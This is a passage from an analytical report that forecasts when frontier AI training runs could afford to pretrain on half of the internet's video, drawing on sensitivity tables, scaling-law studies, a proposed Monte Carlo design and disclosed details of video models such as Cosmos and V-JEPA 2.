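| Price-performance | 1.66 to 1.36 times a year | Late 2030 to late 2031 | 1.0 | 2.3 times a year |
| Passes | 1 to 2 | Mid-2031 to early 2032 | 0.8 | None |
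| Preparation | 0 to 12% extra compute | Mid-2031 | 0.1 | None |

The top three inputs move the date much more than the rest, but their order means little because it depends on where a forecaster sets the ends of each range. Only five inputs can bring the date to 2030 within their ranges, and the usable share barely does. A better estimate of the starting compute would help but wouldn't settle the date.

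With fivefold growth, training becomes affordable in mid-2029 in the base case, and changes to the token rate, model size, budget share or starting compute move the date 43 per cent less. But a token rate of 290 instead of 200, or a budget share of 12 per cent instead of 25, would still push it past 2030.

Stricter filtering lowers the usable share and makes the date earlier, because it leaves less video to train on and so makes the target smaller. A forecaster who holds the target at 5 trillion seconds should leave the usable share and the stock out of the ranking, since neither then affects the date.

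The budget share matters more under the shared-run rule. Cutting video's share of pretraining from half to a tenth requires 25 times as much compute under that rule, instead of 5 times, and the spread in projected dates due to the budget share grows from 2.5 years to 4.4.

The number of passes over the data could move the date further than the table suggests. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a 2023 experiment on text in which training on the same data up to about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much fresh data. Five passes would delay the base case by 1.8 years, but a developer with trillions of seconds of video has little need to repeat it.

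Preparation delays the crossover by only about six weeks, though it would matter much more for the 200-billion-parameter model. The 12 per cent covers curating the whole stock and encoding the chosen video at 720p.

### Token rate and model size are not independent

In the table, training compute scales with the square of the token rate. This assumes that a developer who halves the number of tokens will also halve the size of the model, but there is now evidence against that assumption for text.

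*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports training about 1,300 language models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters while varying how many bytes of text each token held. The best ratio of bytes to parameters stayed nearly constant, at about 60 for English, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell as each token held more text. This means the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is not fundamental. The best model size depended on the amount of text and hardly at all on how finely the tokenizer divided it.

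If the model stays the same size for a fixed body of text, better compression reduces compute in proportion to the tokens, because the model processes fewer of them. For video, k would then be 1 for the token rate and still 2 for the number of seconds. The base case has 2.5 trillion parameters for 5 trillion seconds, or half a parameter per second. If that ratio is fixed, the spread in dates from the token rate halves to 3.7 years, and 70 tokens a second gives a date in spring 2030 instead of early 2029. The yearly tokenizer gain needed for 2030 rises from 1.25 to about 1.6.

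Video may not follow this pattern. Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained on English padded with a dummy byte after every real one, which doubles the bytes without adding information. The best ratio rose from 62 bytes per parameter to 91. It would have stayed at 62 if only the number of bytes mattered, and risen to 124 if only the amount of information did. Raw video contains a lot of repetition, so pixels are a poor measure of how large the model should be. Video tokenizers also discard detail, which text tokenizers do not, and that may well justify a smaller model. The value of k for the token rate probably lies between 1 and 2.

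In the same experiments, the best amount of compression fell slowly as compute rose, from about 3.7 bytes per token at 1e20 FLOP to 3.3 at 2e21. This is a reason to doubt that frontier developers will push the token rate as low as tokenizers allow. But we can't use the trend to predict where they will stop, because extending the fitted formula to 1e28 FLOP gives an absurd result for ordinary text tokenizers, less than half a byte per token.

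Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, found a different link between the two inputs. They trained models to predict the next image in 8.6 years of recorded play from one video game. With 256 tokens per image, the best number of training tokens grew as compute^0.51, close to the square law. With 540 tokens per image, it grew as compute^0.37, so doubling the training tokens would take about 6.5 times the compute, instead of 4 times under the square law. They saw the same tendency in robot footage and in text. High token rates may therefore increase the compute needed by more than the table implies, because they raise both the number of tokens and the power k.

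The two studies disagree about what changes with the tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues find that the exponents hardly depend on it, while Pearce and colleagues find that they do. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't vary the token rate and the model-size rule independently.

Studies still disagree on the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports an even split between parameters and tokens for vision, which supports the square law, but Tong and colleagues found that vision needs relatively more data. At 2.5-fold growth, a tenfold error in tokens moves the date by 5.0 years with the even split and by 4.0 years with Tong and colleagues' exponent of 0.63. This one-year difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the token rate.

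### Why price-performance matters so little, and when it takes over

Price-performance ranks ninth of the eleven assumptions in the table, despite the attention it gets in discussions of AI hardware. The measured growth of frontier runs already includes it, so a forecaster needs a separate assumption about it only when estimating growth from spending and hardware.

While spending is rising fast, it affects the date more than hardware does. On Epoch AI's figures, hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. Varying price-performance across its whole 90 per cent interval shifts the base-case date by four months at fivefold growth and by a year at 2.5-fold growth.

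The long-run rate is also steadier than the recent yearly figures suggest. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more than those bought in 2024. But Epoch AI also finds the GB300 of 2025 about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016. That is 1.49-fold a year over nine years, the same as the recent fitted trend.

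This changes when spending stops growing and further progress depends only on price-performance. A tenfold improvement takes 4.5 years at 1.66-fold annual growth and 7.5 years at 1.36-fold. The dense video-scaled model needs 1.2e30 FLOP, and if fivefold annual growth in compute ends at the start of 2029, compute would still be short by a factor of 48. Hardware improvements alone would close that gap by mid-2036 at the faster rate and by mid-2041 at the slower one.

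The low end of the newer interval, 1.36-fold a year, may be too high. In its work on the length of training runs, Epoch AI used an earlier estimate of 1.35-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 1.47. At 1.25-fold a year, a tenfold gain takes over ten years. The 1.49 figure is in constant dollars, so a budget that stays flat in current dollars buys only 1.45 times as much compute each year.

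### What a slowdown does

If the frontier run hasn't reached the required size before growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, each remaining factor of ten takes about 6.8 years. The timing of the slowdown can then matter more than the rate of growth before it. One more year of fivefold growth before the slowdown would bring the crossover forward by 3.8 years, because the run would grow as much in that year as in 4.8 years at the slower rate. One more year of 2.5-fold growth would bring it forward by 1.7 years.

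If fivefold growth lasts until the start of 2030 instead of the start of 2029, the crossover for the dense video-scaled model moves from mid-2040 to late 2036.

A slowdown also magnifies every other error, since a factor of two in the required compute moves the date by two years at 1.4-fold annual growth but by five months at fivefold growth. Two forecasters who agree about nearly everything can therefore give dates a decade apart if one puts the crossover just before the slowdown and the other just after.

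The base case is less sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth because it needs much less compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year through 2028 and 1.4-fold a year after that, the run becomes affordable in mid-2031, about the same time as with steady 2.5-fold growth. In the worst case, compute grows 2.5-fold a year only until the start of 2029, when it is still short by a factor of 9.6. Growth then slows to 1.4-fold a year, which delays the date to late 2035.

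Growth in spending on the largest run is more likely to slow than to stop. Epoch AI describes it as natural to expect frontier companies' revenue growth to fall from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 per cent, and then to 20 or 30 per cent. Suppose spending on the largest run followed that pattern from 2027, with one year at each of the first three rates and 25 per cent a year after that. If price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, the base case would cross in early 2031 and the dense video-scaled model in late 2035. Revenue in 2026 has grown faster than this pattern assumes, so the slowdown may start later.

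### A Monte Carlo version

A Monte Carlo simulation can give the probability that training becomes affordable before 2030, which changing one input at a time can't do. The simulation draws every input at random from a distribution, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability is the fraction of draws in which the date falls before 2030.

In 2022, Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths for the compute of the largest training runs, and the design is a useful template. To capture uncertainty about growth, it resampled its data on past systems and refitted the trend each time. It also drew the date when growth would slow to the pace of Moore's law from a mixture of three scenarios: about 8 more years of fast growth (75 per cent weight), 12 years (20 per cent) and 18 years (5 per cent).

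The formula that blends the fast and slow rates has two flaws that shouldn't be copied. It is meant to weight the rates equally at the drawn date, but it gives the fast rate 61 per cent. As printed, it also applies the blended rate to all the years since 2022, so a later slowdown reduces growth that has already happened. Compounding month by month avoids this. The range was also too narrow. Its upper end for 2025 was 1.4e26 FLOP, less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4.

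The low and high values from earlier steps can serve as 10th and 90th percentiles for the video projection, which is how Denain and Wu set up their simulation of training costs.

| Input | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video stock, late 2026 (trillion seconds) | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Usable share | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Tokens per second | 70 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Video's share of pretraining | 10% | 50% | 60% |
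| Frontier run, start of 2027 (FLOP) | 5e26 | 1e27 | 2e27 |
| Annual growth before the slowdown | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Years from 2027 to the slowdown | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An ordinary log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, won't fit the lopsided rows. One with 10th and 90th percentiles of 70 and 2,000 tokens has a median of 374, nearly double the central value. A split version keeps all three numbers. Draw z from a standard normal distribution and set

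- value = median × (90th percentile ÷ median)^(z ÷ 1.28) if z is positive
- value = median × (median ÷ 10th percentile)^(z ÷ 1.28) if z is negative

and cap the usable share at 100 per cent. The remaining inputs are simpler:

- Pretraining's share of the run, p, is uniform between 20 and 80 per cent.
- The yearly tokenizer gain follows a triangular distribution from 1 to 2 with its peak at 1, which has a median of 1.29. The gain stops when the rate reaches 70 tokens a second, and a draw that starts below 70 gets no gain.
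- Price-performance is log-normal, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1.25 and 1.66. It sets the growth of the frontier run after the slowdown, unless growth was already slower.
- The video stock grows 1.2-fold a year, and the developer makes one pass.

With S for the usable seconds, T for the tokens and v for video's share of pretraining, the frontier run needed is

- 1.2e12 × T ÷ (p × v) for the fixed-size model
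- 0.015 × T² ÷ (p × v) for a model with 400 tokens per parameter
- 0.3 × (T ÷ v)² ÷ p for the shared run with 20 tokens per parameter

Weights of 25, 50 and 25 per cent for the three rules are a reasonable start, but they are only a judgement. To allow for the finding about bytes, half of the draws under the second rule can instead use 3 × S × T ÷ (p × v), which fixes the model at half a parameter per second of video.

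For each draw, the program advances one month at a time, updating the frontier run, the stock and the token rate, and records the first month in which the run is large enough. Draws that never reach that point by 2060 count as "later" and stay in the total, because dropping them would inflate the probability of an early date. With 10,000 draws, random error in the probability is about one percentage point at most.

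Some inputs should be correlated. A tokenizer that reaches a low rate by losing information may force the developer to use more footage or a larger model, so low token rates should tend to come with high usable shares. A mild correlation of −0.3 between their z values would narrow the range of token counts, because a low value of one factor would tend to offset a high value of the other. Faster growth also exhausts money and chips sooner, which suggests a correlation of about −0.5 between growth and the years to the slowdown. Two inputs' z values have a correlation of r if z₁ and z are drawn independently and z₂ = r × z₁ + √(1 − r²) × z.

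Each run of the simulation should draw market-wide conditions only once. In each of their 50,000 runs, Denain and Wu drew one utilisation rate and one price per chip-hour and applied them to all the models. Separate draws for each model would have let the errors cancel and made the total look too certain. In this projection, each run should likewise use the same draw of price-performance for every year after the slowdown.

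Each input's contribution to the spread can be measured by fixing it at its median, rerunning the simulation and seeing how much the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile dates narrows. The reductions won't add up to 100 per cent, because the inputs interact. The model-size rule has no median, so the simulation needs a separate run under each rule. Epoch AI treated investment this way when it projected the number of large AI models, using separate scenarios for investment and intervals for inputs such as price-performance. The overall figure should appear with the probability assigned to each rule, because it depends heavily on those probabilities. The median date is a better summary than the mean, because a few draws that fall after the slowdown can make the mean years later.

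### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count hardware gains twice. Growth in training compute already includes gains in price-performance, but the two figures often appear side by side. Multiplying 2.5-fold annual growth in compute by 1.49 for price-performance moves the base case from mid-2031 to early 2030, sixteen months too early. At fivefold growth, the error is about six months. Dividing a forecast's compute growth by 1.49 reveals the error, because the result should be the growth in spending. For example, a forecast of 7.45-fold growth in compute implies that spending grows fivefold a year, but the measured rate is 3.5-fold.

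Comparing token rates measured at different resolutions and frame rates can greatly exaggerate progress. At its strongest compression, Cosmos uses 10,800 tokens per second of 720p video. VideoFlexTok, fifteen months later, uses 67, about 160 times fewer. A factor of 42 comes from VideoFlexTok's smaller input, which is 256 × 256 pixels at 8 frames a second. The remaining factor of 3.8 is the increase in pixels per token, from about 2,000 to 7,800, and part of that increase comes from losing detail.

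A forecaster who extends tokenizer gains without a floor on tokens per second will eventually project something impossible. At a twofold gain each year, 200 tokens a second falls to 3 by early 2033, the number a transcript of the speech takes. The missing floor skews the forecast well before then. For the dense video-scaled model at 2.5-fold growth, a twofold yearly gain with no floor puts the crossover in early 2030, at 24 tokens a second. A floor of 70 tokens a second moves the crossover to mid-2032.

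The largest of these errors is treating a company's total compute as the budget for one run. Starting from the 2e28 FLOP that OpenAI's whole capacity could have performed in a year, instead of 1e27, brings the base case forward by more than three years, to early 2028. That starting run is implausibly large because it would have been 40 times the size of Grok 4's and would have left no chips for research or for serving users.

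Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of its largest training run grew at the same rate only if that run's share of total spending stayed the same.

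## Checking the projection against real video training runs

In the base case, the crossover comes in mid-2029 if frontier compute grows fivefold a year and in mid-2031 if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Developers' accounts of their own video models provide a separate check because they include how much footage developers collected and how much of it they used. The stock of 10 trillion seconds is about 2.8 billion hours, and the example's 5 trillion seconds is about 1.4 billion hours.

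### The largest video training sets

Developers collect far more video than they train on, and people often confuse the two figures. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* reports that NVIDIA collected 20 million hours of video, which is 0.7 per cent of the stock. The clips it kept for pretraining come to only about 830,000 hours if they average 30 seconds, yet *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cosmos model as trained on 20 million hours.

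NVIDIA's second generation, Cosmos-Predict2.5, started from 35 million hours of video. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that the company cut this footage into over 6 billion clips, averaging at most 21 seconds each. NVIDIA kept about 200 million of them, or some 1.2 million hours if they were of average length. Its filters had become much stricter, and about 4 per cent of clips passed, down from 30 per cent.

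For the third generation, *Cosmos 3* reports 347.7 million clips from 3 billion raw videos but doesn't give the total hours. If the clips average 20 to 30 seconds, they total about 2 to 3 million hours. More than half of the clips with usable sound last at least 30 seconds, which suggests the total is closer to 3 million.

| Model | Date | Hours collected | Share of stock | Hours kept for training | Largest model (parameters) | Training compute (FLOP) |
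|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | January 2025 | 20 million | 0.7% | About 0.8 million | At least 4 billion | Under 8e25 for all models |
| V-JEPA 2 | June 2025 | 1.7 million | 0.06% | Over 1 million | 1 billion | About 3e22 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | November 2025 | 35 million | 1.3% | About 1.2 million | 14 billion | Unknown |
| FDM-1 | February 2026 | 11 million | 0.4% | "A portion" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
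| Cosmos 3 | June 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | 2 to 3 million | 32 billion (generator) | At least 3.4e24 |

The compute figures for V-JEPA 2 and the larger Cosmos 3 model are derived. Assran and colleagues estimated that training V-JEPA 2 at high resolution throughout would take about 60 GPU-years on A100 chips. They raised the resolution only at the end, which cut this 8.4-fold to about seven GPU-years, or 3e22 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The larger Cosmos 3 model has 32 billion parameters for generating video and processed 17.86 trillion tokens in pretraining, which gives 3.4e24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Attention over its sequences of up to 74,000 tokens could more than double that.

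Cosmos 3's raw collection may be much bigger than any earlier one. The videos behind Cosmos-Predict2.5 averaged about ten and a half minutes, close to the YouTube mean. If the 3 billion videos behind Cosmos 3 were as long, they would total 525 million hours, or 19 per cent of the stock. A more cautious estimate uses NVIDIA's statement that the training data came from tens of billions of images and clips. If that means at least 20 billion, subtracting the 7.8 billion images leaves 12 billion clips, or about 70 million hours at 21 seconds each. Both figures are inferences, but even the lower one is twice the largest total that NVIDIA has disclosed.

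### How fast the sets have grown

NVIDIA's disclosed collection grew from 20 million to 35 million hours in ten months, or about twofold a year. At that rate it would reach 1.4 billion hours, half the stock, in spring 2031. The number of clips kept for pretraining grew 2.4-fold a year from January 2025 to June 2026. Starting from 2 to 3 million hours, that trend would reach half the stock in the second half of 2033.

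Both trends are weakly supported because they rest on two or three data points from one company. If V-JEPA 2's 1.7 million hours count as the record for mid-2025, the largest training set grew by a factor of at most 1.7 in the following year. At that rate, training sets would not reach half the stock of video until 2038 or later. The YouTube collection that supplied most of V-JEPA 2's footage dates from 2022, so training sets of about this size are not new.

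The collection trend could also be too slow. If NVIDIA had gathered 70 million hours by June 2026, its collection would reach half the stock in late 2029. If it had gathered 525 million hours, it would reach half in late 2026, but that date is extrapolated from a guess and is weak evidence about NVIDIA's plans.

### Why developers use less video than they could afford

The trend in training hours puts the date two to four years later than the base case does. A lack of compute doesn't explain the gap, because a frontier developer could already afford to train on far more video than anyone is known to have used. An informal estimate puts the training compute of GPT-6 Astra at 9e26 FLOP. If a quarter of that had gone to video, it would have covered about 120 trillion tokens, or 170 million hours, on the base-case assumptions of 200 tokens a second and 400 tokens per parameter. That is about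 60 to 90 times as much footage as NVIDIA kept for Cosmos 3.

Most of the gap comes from the token rate. The video tokenizer in *Cosmos 3* turns each block of 32 × 32 pixels across 4 frames into one token. At 24 frames a second, that is about 2,300 tokens a second for 832 × 480 video and 5,400 for 720p. At the lower rate, the quarter of Astra's compute would cover only 14 million hours, a twelfth as much. NVIDIA was building a video generator, so it used enough tokens to produce a sharp picture, which a general-purpose model might not need.

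The rest of the gap reflects a smaller run. NVIDIA trained the two released Cosmos 3 models on 3,072 chips, together about as fast as 7,700 H100s, compared with the 10,000 H100s used for the first Cosmos. Frontier language models grew severalfold over the same period, so the budgets of specialised video models are a poor guide to how much video a frontier run could include.

Filtering is a different kind of obstacle because a larger budget doesn't remove it. A developer that filtered as NVIDIA does would never train on a large share of the internet's video. Keeping 4 per cent of the 10-trillion-second stock, well below the 20 per cent used earlier as the strict case, would leave about 110 million hours, which an Astra-sized budget already covers.

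A developer training a general-purpose frontier model would probably keep more video than NVIDIA did for Cosmos-Predict2.5, because footage that is useless for one purpose can be the main training material for another. NVIDIA wanted a model of the physical world, so it removed video games, animation and clips with a lot of on-screen text. FDM-1 learns from screen recordings, where the text is essential.

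The compute-based date is therefore the better estimate of when somebody *could* train on half the video. The trend in hours assumes specialised developers carry on as they are, and a frontier developer with access to the footage could far exceed it in a single run.

Cosmos 3 also provides a rough check on the model-size rules. NVIDIA trained the larger model on about 560 tokens per generator parameter in pretraining, and the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters and 31 trillion tokens, on about 3,900. Both ratios fall between the base case's 400 and the fixed-size rule's 5,000, far above the compute-optimal 20. They are imperfect evidence about a frontier run because both generators started from the weights of an existing vision-language model and had less to learn from scratch.

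### What video pretraining has improved

A developer that could afford the training run would still need a reason to do it. The run is easiest to justify for models that predict physical events. Assran and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2 could predict people's next actions in recordings of them cooking. The correct action was among the model's top five predictions 39.7 per cent of the time by the benchmark's measure, a 44 per cent relative improvement on the previous best model.

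To try the model on robots, the researchers then froze its video encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm and the arm's recorded positions. Given a picture of the goal, the system searches for a sequence of movements whose predicted result most resembles that picture. It makes the first movement and then plans again. In two laboratories absent from the training data, it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the target in all three reaching tests, and it could also pick up objects and put them down.

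This is good evidence that a video model needs very little robot data, but it doesn't measure what the million hours contributed, because the system was compared with two other systems and not with a version of itself without video pretraining. *Cosmos 3* has a similar weakness. A version adapted to control a robot arm scored 39.7 on NVIDIA's chosen test of robot control, against 28.1 for π0.5, a specialised robot model. However, NVIDIA had also trained it on 61,300 hours of video paired with actions, including 41,300 hours from head-mounted cameras. The higher score could come from that data, the size of the model or ordinary internet video.

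In a cleaner comparison, Standard Intelligence fine-tuned FDM-1 and a baseline on the same driving data. The baseline had the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video. FDM-1 started out more accurate at predicting the driver's key presses and improved faster with more driving data. The company takes this as evidence that learning to use a computer carries over to the real world, though the test is narrow.

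The company's method for computer use also gives a reason to want more video. The company first trained a model on 40,000 hours of recordings of contractors that included their key presses and mouse movements, then used that model to label the other 11 million hours. In early tests, models trained on these automatic labels were better at controlling the mouse and operating interfaces than models trained on the contractors' data. Progress on typing was slower, which the company blames on errors in the labels. If this method works widely, models could learn from any screen recording on the internet.

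There is much less evidence about general reasoning. Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on text and video predicted text slightly better than one trained on the text alone. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that training on video helps a model solve harder problems.

### A test of reasoning through video generation

*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much compute a video model needs before it gets the facts right as well as the appearance. The model receives a first frame showing a solved 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine turns, and it generates 3.3 seconds of video showing those turns. Only three of the cube's six faces are visible, so stickers disappear and later return in other positions. The model has to keep track of the hidden stickers to colour them correctly when they return.

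The team trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 8 million videos each, and counted the frame after each turn of the cube as correct only if all 12 visible stickers were right. The models soon drew convincing cubes, but with the wrong colours. One model needed 17 times as much compute to get the stickers right after four turns as to reproduce the cube's shape.

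With about 9e18 FLOP, a 70-million-parameter model got 44.6 per cent of frames right and the 1-billion-parameter model got 0.3 per cent. The larger model needed 2.7e20 FLOP to reach 83.7 per cent. Increasing a 120-million-parameter model's training data from 5 million to 8 million videos raised its accuracy only from 48.1 to 49.3 per cent. This small gain agrees with the driving experiments of Besnier and colleagues and is another reason to doubt that a small model would gain much from the last trillion seconds of footage.

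Prediction error was a poor guide to accuracy. After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower error than the 70-million-parameter model but got only 3.7 per cent of frames right, compared with 41.0 per cent for the smaller model. This matters for the projection because every model-size rule comes from experiments that minimise prediction error. A developer who cares about correct predictions might need a different model size, or much more compute, than those rules suggest.

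The improvement that took the least compute came from adding a different training signal. Guo and colleagues had a 20-million-parameter model predict the colours of all 24 stickers as well as the video, and use those predictions to guide the video it generated. Accuracy rose from 31.1 to 67.3 per cent with the same number of videos. A 550-million-parameter model trained on video alone needed 30 times as much compute to do equally well. A tiny model that handled only colours, with no video, got the final state right 94 per cent of the time after 20 turns, using less than a hundredth of the compute that the 1-billion-parameter video model used.

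The experiment shows that learning hidden facts from video can be very inefficient, but it leaves open how much a large frontier model with other knowledge would struggle. The 8 million videos come to about 7,500 hours of one toy filmed from one angle, and a model trained on all of them still made mistakes. However, these models began with no knowledge, and the best of them used about a three-millionth of Astra's estimated compute. Accuracy was still improving with size. The team extrapolated to 98 per cent accuracy in two ways, but the answers differed so much that it calls them illustrative.

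### Most of the video or a small part of it

Experiments better support the argument for a small, well-chosen set of videos. When Assran and colleagues increased their dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by 1.0 point. Curating the largest source, by selecting scenes similar to those in smaller, cleaner datasets, raised accuracy by 1.4 points compared with using that source uncurated. Enlarging the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters raised it by 1.5 points.

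The sampling weights support the same conclusion. The big YouTube collection made up over 90 per cent of the hours but only 19 per cent of the training samples. A 168-hour set of short clips of hand movements supplied 5.6 per cent. An hour of those clips therefore counted nearly 3,000 times as much as an hour of general YouTube video.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues went further in *InternVideo-Next*, training on 1.1 million videos, a twentieth of the number used for V-JEPA 2. The two encoders were the same size and each took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Theirs scored 88.4 per cent on recognising human actions, compared with 83.3 for V-JEPA 2, and 73.0 on a test that depends on motion, compared with 72.0. This overstates what the smaller dataset achieved, because their encoder also learned to match SigLIP2, an image model trained on some 10 billion captioned pictures, and much of its information about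 objects came from that model. SigLIP2 is weak on motion, however, and much of the motion score came from a second stage of training in which the model predicted hidden parts of the videos.

One argument for using most of the video is that these experiments are limited. They mostly test recognition, which a few million well-chosen clips may cover, and they use encoders of about a billion parameters or fewer. A model a thousand times larger can store detail that a small one can't. Assran and colleagues found that their larger models gained more from the full mixture than from the curated YouTube footage alone.

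Training on a larger share of internet video would also cover more rare events. NVIDIA found that even its huge corpus gave Cosmos 3 little exposure to robots, warehouses and unusual traffic, and that the model often handled them poorly. Trillions of seconds of video include footage of nearly every tool, accident and repair, but people can't write filters to select things they haven't thought of. A filter tuned to today's tests will also discard some footage that later proves useful, as game footage and screen recordings have proved to be.

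NVIDIA responded to the shortage by simulating the missing scenes and giving the best clips more weight. A developer with money for one more large run would probably do something similar, and would stop well short of half the internet's video unless larger experiments showed continued gains. Under the base-case assumptions, developers can already afford to train on 140 million hours, a tenth of the amount in the example. Training on that much would depart further from current practice than any published run has.

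### Observations that should move the date

Four kinds of disclosure would justify revising the projection. The table changes one base-case input at a time.

| If a frontier developer discloses | Crossover at 2.5 times a year | Crossover at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (base case) | Mid-2031 | Mid-2029 |
| 100 tokens per second of video | Late 2029 | Late 2028 |
| 2,300 tokens per second, as for Cosmos 3 at 832 × 480 pixels | Late 2036 | Mid-2032 |
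| 560 tokens per parameter, as in the larger Cosmos 3 model | Early 2031 | Mid-2029 |
| 3,900 tokens per parameter, as in the smaller one | Late 2028 | Early 2028 |
| 5 per cent of the run's compute spent on video | Early 2033 | Mid-2030 |

A token rate is worth acting on only if it comes from a general-purpose model and the developer reports the resolution and frame rate.

Model size is useful only if the developer reports the number of active parameters in the network that handles the video and the number of tokens it processed.

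Developers are least likely to disclose how they split compute between video and text, but there are signs that video's share could be lower than the quarter assumed so far. Video made up under 5 per cent of the 22 million samples used to pretrain the part of Cosmos 3 that learns to understand images and language. Its share of the compute was probably higher, because a video sample can hold more tokens than an image. But NVIDIA has more reason than most developers to favour video, so others may give it a smaller share.

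Disclosed training hours help forecasters judge how likely anyone is to train on half the stock of video, but they don't change the compute required. If a frontier developer reports training on 100 million hours by the end of 2027, the largest training set will have grown about tenfold a year since Cosmos 3, and that trend would reach half the stock in early 2029. Compute would then be the more likely limit, and the dates in the table would become forecasts of an actual run. If the largest set is still below 10 million hours by then, a forecaster should keep the crossover date where it is and lower the probability that a run on half the video follows soon after. The figure has to be hours used in training, because a developer may collect 100 million hours and train on only a small fraction of them.
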